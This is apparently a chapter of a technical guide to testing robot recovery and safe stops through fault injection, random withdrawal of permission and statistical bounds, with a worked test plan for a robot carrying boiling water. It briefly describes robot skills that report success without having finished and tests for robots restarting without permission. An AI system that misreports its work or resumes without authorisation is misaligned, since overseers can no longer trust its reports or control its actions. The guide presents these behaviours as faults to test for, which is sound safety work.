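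## Testing recovery paths before deployment

A recovery contract states what a robot should do after a failure. To find out whether the robot does this, engineers have to make it fail on purpose at many different points and check where it ends up.

### Why ordinary tests miss recovery

An ordinary test starts with everything in its proper place and measures how often the robot finishes the task. A robot that rarely makes mistakes can score well without ever having to recover from one. A failed attempt scores zero, whether the robot put a pan of boiling water down safely or dropped it on someone.

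Asking an AI planner what it would do is easy, but its written answers are a poor guide to what a robot will do. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, tested models with 1,200 questions about filmed physical tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 out of 100 on the questions about recovering from unexpected events. Yet when it controlled a simulated arm in the LEAF tests, the same model corrected an error in most of its successful runs.

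### Starting the test after the failure

*LIBERO-RECOVER* begins where an ordinary test would already have gone wrong. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A state counts as a recoverable failure if it meets four conditions:

- The robot's own action caused it.
- The robot has not achieved the goal.
- Carrying on with the current plan won't achieve it.
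- Some other sequence of actions still could.

The benchmark leaves out failures that the robot can't recover from, so it can include a bowl that the gripper has knocked over but not a broken one.

To collect failure states, the researchers let six models attempt 130 tasks without interfering. A vision-language model marked when each attempt went wrong, and the researchers took the simulator's state from that part of the run. Human reviewers checked the descriptions of the failures. This produced 2,178 starting points. Each test restores one, moves the loose objects by up to 2 cm and gives a model 26 seconds to finish the original task. In half the runs the gripper starts closed, so the model may have to open it first.

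The researchers sorted the failures by what recovery requires. These are the results of one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on the largest group of tasks:

| What the robot has to do | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | It missed an object that hasn't moved | 39.4% |
| Adapt the action | A pot has fallen over and needs a different grip | 20.6% |
| Restore the object first | A bowl has to go back where the task needs it | 10.1% |
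| Clear something else away | A bowl blocks the way to a bottle | 0% |

The tests covered four VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5) and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change (Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy). None of the six succeeded at the hardest level in this group. GR00T's average fell from 86.5% on ordinary tasks to 17.8% after a failure. The researchers report that OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 20.8%, although its published scores for the four groups average 23.0%. Scores on ordinary tasks were also a poor predictor of which model recovers better. On the largest group, Wan2-Policy beat GR00T by 14.4 percentage points in ordinary tests but trailed it by 5 points after failures.

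The researchers deliberately chose hard starting points, using situations in which such models had already gone wrong, so the score of a fifth doesn't measure how often the models recover from everyday mistakes. The score also depends on finishing the task, so a safe stop needs a separate test.

The researchers also restarted one failed GR00T run from states saved every second. The model could still stack the bowls from the first two states but not from any later one. An engineer could search for a plan's point of no return in the same way, by finding the last state from which this particular model recovers. Recovery may still be physically possible from later states.

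### How to inject a fault

Testing a safe stop usually requires fault injection, which means causing a failure deliberately and observing the response. One test goes like this:

1. Choose the failure. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, list 19 types for their simulator FailBench, including a stuck joint, a weakening grip, delayed commands and a total loss of power. *BT-Agent* (2026) adds skills that report success without having finished, such as a button press that stops short of the button.
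2. Choose the moment, and tie it to an event, such as half a second after the pan leaves the hob. A fixed clock time may fall in a different step on the next run.
3. Set up the world: how full the pan is, where people are standing and which surfaces are free.
4. Trigger the failure and confirm that it took effect.
5. Compare the final state with the required one, and record how long the robot took to reach it.
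6. Try to restart the robot without permission.

Testers can easily skip the confirmation in step 4, but a fault that never took effect would look like a perfect recovery. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) describes a laboratory where an emergency stop was still engaged from earlier, and the software recorded 48 seconds of a drone sitting on the ground as a trial. Lorite-Mora then added automatic checks and injected faults to test them. The checks rejected every faulty trial they covered, but faults that no working check covered got into the results and changed them.

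*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) shows what to record in step 5. When one rotor failed in simulation, the drone took 1.3 seconds on average to detect the failure and landed about 0.65 metres from the centre of the landing zone. It recovered in eight of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Step 6 needs more than one restart attempt. After an operator stop, Lorite-Mora's software blocks the drone from restarting for 120 seconds. An attempt after ten seconds would fail, but after three minutes the block would have expired without anyone lifting it. That may be adequate in a laboratory where the operator checks the drone before every trial. If only an authorised person may release the robot, the tester should also try restarting it after a long wait, after a reboot and after a lost network connection returns.

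### What injected faults have revealed

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected 1,600 faults into simulations of a two-armed robot. Two learned policies controlled the robot in six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. The faults included hidden objects, altered instructions, slippery surfaces and delayed arm movements.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The robot met the intended hazard and broke a safety rule | 699 |
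| It met the hazard without breaking a rule | 531 |
| It failed the task in an ordinary way, without a safety violation | 370 |

The last group shows why a fault may take effect without testing the recovery. If the robot drops the block before the handover, the run cannot test how it handles a fault in the handover. Of the 1,230 runs that did reach the hazard, 57% included a rule violation. Tian and colleagues paired each run with a control in which the fault had no effect, and none of these controls falsely reported a violation.

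In a separate experiment, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule in 281 of 1,661 valid runs with injected faults. Some of these violations were mild. In one, the robot put a container down in the wrong place before finishing correctly. That is harmless with an empty container but not with a pan of boiling water, so the tester has to base the safety rules on what the robot is carrying. The study tested the learned policies without a separate safe stop, so its rates don't apply to robots that have one.

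The moment of the fault can decide the result. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested what happens when a pilot takes over from a drone's software during takeoff. They ran 20 simulated flights for each range of delays:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Flights that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
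| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

A tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the failures, which Chambers and colleagues traced to the autopilot's mode. The command failed every time while the autopilot was in its initial mode and never after it switched to the mode for automatic flight. Testers should therefore cover every mode as well as a range of times. The team also checked its simulated findings on physical drones.

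### Withdrawing permission at random

In the random-moment test that Gill-Lakhowal recommends, nothing breaks. The tester withdraws the robot's permission and compares what it does with the approved exit.

Testers need a written list of the exits before the test, or they may be tempted to approve whatever the robot did. For the pan, the list can give the safe stop for each step, such as the nearest free heatproof surface during the drive. The tester records when the withdrawal was sent, when the motors first responded, every action in between and the final state. If the robot drives past a free surface and puts the pan down beside the sink, it fails the test even though it ended in a safe state. The slowest response matters more than the average because the exit has to work even when the robot responds that slowly.

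A tester who withdraws permission at random moments across the whole plan can miss a short step. If the plan takes 60 seconds and releasing the pan takes one, there is a 19% chance that none of 100 random withdrawals falls during the release. The tester can avoid this by choosing the same number of random moments within each step. Some withdrawals should also come while the robot is already recovering. In other tests, the tester should restore permission halfway through the exit, to check that the robot doesn't resume its old plan with the pan in a new place.

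### A test plan for the boiling water

The plan with the pan has five steps: grasp, lift, drive, pour and release. With six types of failure and ten stopping moments in each step, a full grid takes 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 runs. The required result depends on the step. For the drive, it could look like this:

| Failure | How the tester causes it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission withdrawn | Cancels the job | Pan on the nearest free heatproof surface |
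| Person in the way | Moves a dummy into the robot's path | Standstill within a second of detection, pan level |
| Grip weakens | Lowers the gripper's force | Robot stays put and lowers the pan to the floor |
| Camera fogs | Blanks the image | Robot stands still, holds the pan level and sounds an alarm |
| Planner stops replying | Cuts its connection | Same as for withdrawn permission |
| Power fails | Disconnects the battery | Wheels locked, pan still in the gripper |

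In all six cases, the robot must also stay stopped until a person has looked at the pan and the floor. Physical runs can use cold water, dyed so that even a small spill is easy to see.

The robot in this example would fail the power test once it was carrying the pan, so the manufacturer should fit a mechanically locking gripper before doing the other 250 runs.

The position of the dummy matters too. Nguyen and colleagues measure the impact of a failure by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity and adding up the results for everything nearby. By this measure, a spill beside a child is much worse than the same spill in an empty kitchen. A robot can reduce the expected harm before anything fails by carrying hot water farther from people, so the tester should also record how far the water is from the dummy.

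### What 300 passes would show

If each recovery fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 pass is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent runs all pass is about 5%. So if all 300 pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. At a 1% failure rate, if 10,000 robots each had to break off one carry a week, about 100 recoveries a week could still fail. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

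But the calculation requires 300 independent samples of the interruptions that happen in real use, and an engineer chose the runs in this grid. Suppose 80% of real interruptions are people stepping in front of the robot while it drives. The grid has only ten runs for that case. If the robot fails 5% of the time in this case, there is still a 60% chance that all ten runs pass. The whole grid could easily pass even if the robot failed in at least 4% of real interruptions.

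The runs aren't independent either. Stopping the robot 2.0 and 2.1 seconds into the same lift is nearly the same test. In the worst case, testing ten moments for each combination of step and failure gives no more information than testing one. That leaves 30 independent runs and a bound of about 10%, even for the grid's own mix of cases.

If the robot passes every test in a grid of failures and plan steps, it has a working response to each listed failure in each step, at least at the tested moments. This testing is good at finding faults that occur every time, such as a missing response to a fogged camera during the pour. It can't find a failure that nobody listed, such as a grasp skill that wrongly reports success.

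Random tests complement a systematic grid of tests. With the same budget of 600 tests, Tian and colleagues' systematic method covered all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault in each of five rounds, while random selection covered 59 to 63. But random selection found 39 distinct patterns of safety failure, compared with 27 for the systematic method.

The manufacturer needs a record of real interruptions to estimate a real failure rate. It could record interruptions in a supervised trial with cold water, draw 300 at random and reproduce each one. The 1% bound would then be justified for homes like those in the trial, if the tests reproduced the interruptions faithfully.

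### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can run thousands of stops without breaking anything, but Tian and colleagues point out that contact forces, sensor readings and controller timing can all differ on a physical robot. How easily a wet handle slips in simulation, for example, depends on settings someone chose, which may not match the real handle.

A simulated brake doesn't wear unless someone enters the wear, and it closes after whatever delay someone has entered. JPL therefore measured the closing times of Perseverance's brakes on a physical rover. The manufacturer should repeat the stopping tests with worn brakes and a full pan.

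People are even harder to simulate. A person may lunge to catch a tilting pan, or jump back into the robot's path. Tests with volunteers, a foam pan and cold water can reveal some of these reactions, although volunteers who know the water is cold may react more calmly.

How closely a simulation matches reality depends on its settings. Lorite-Mora cites a comparison of robot navigation in which the correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.18 to 0.84 after researchers tuned the simulator. A team needs physical tests to find out how closely its own simulation matches reality. For the pan, it could run all 300 cases in simulation, then repeat on the physical robot at least one case for each of the 30 combinations of step and failure. If a physical run ended differently from the simulated one, the team would have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated runs that the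 error affected.

Simulation is the better tool for some questions, such as what happens when hundreds of robots call for help at once.

### Making the recovery fail

Failsafes can cause failures, as Chambers and colleagues point out, so some tests should inject a second fault after the recovery has begun. Testing every pair of faults would take too long, so the tester can concentrate on faults that take away one of the four things the robot needs to put the pan down, such as its grip or its view of a free surface. Removing each of the four in turn, for all 30 combinations of step and first failure, adds at most 120 runs. The tester can also put another pot on the chosen surface just before the robot gets there.

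Some pairs of faults, such as a weak grip and a fogged camera, have no safe outcome when they occur together. For these pairs, the tester should check that the robot refuses to pick up boiling water if either fault is already present. The same applies to backup parts, which may fail without anyone noticing. If the second camera has been dead for a month, the robot has lost its protection against steam. Before the job, the tester should disconnect such parts one at a time and check that the robot won't start.

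The plan also needs to be tested without faults, because a robot that puts the pan down whenever a shadow crosses the floor might pass every fault test and still be useless. *BT-Agent* therefore compares normal and faulty runs using the same tasks and settings.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested, and a change meant to improve recovery can affect other behaviour. *LIBERO-RECOVER* retrained two models on a mix of ordinary demonstrations and 3,184 recoveries steered by people. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after failures rose from 20.8% to 25.4%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. GR00T improved slightly on both.

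Recovery became less successful as the researchers increased the number of movements a model carried out before it received a new image, from 4 to 32. A developer might change this setting to make the robot's motion smoother without expecting it to affect recovery.

How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New grasp skill | The 60 runs in the grasp step, and any others whose recovery involves gripping or putting down the pan |
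| New AI planner | All 300, because the robot may move differently in every step |
| New gripper or brakes | Physical tests of holding and stopping, then the simulated runs that rely on those measurements |
| New safety settings | Every test that involves a stop |

A separate safety channel reduces the retesting needed when the planner changes. Measured stopping distances remain valid if the robot keeps to the same limits on speed and load. The tests of where the pan ends up still have to be repeated, because the robot may hold the pan differently or carry it past other surfaces under the new planner.

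Recording each test's settings lets engineers reproduce a failure, fix it and check the fix under the same conditions. Tian and colleagues save the model version, simulator version, fault settings and random seeds for every test. When they repeated all 1,600 fault runs with the same settings, the safety-relevant behaviour was the same each time. Engineers should also test faults at new random moments after every update, because a model that passes the old tests may fail at moments they don't cover.

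If a physical run takes five minutes, including refilling the pan, retesting with 300 runs takes 25 hours. A manufacturer that updates its planner every week could hardly repeat them all by hand, but it could run the full grid in simulation and do 30 physical runs in two and a half hours. Until the new version passes, the robot can keep using the old one for boiling water and try the new one on laundry.
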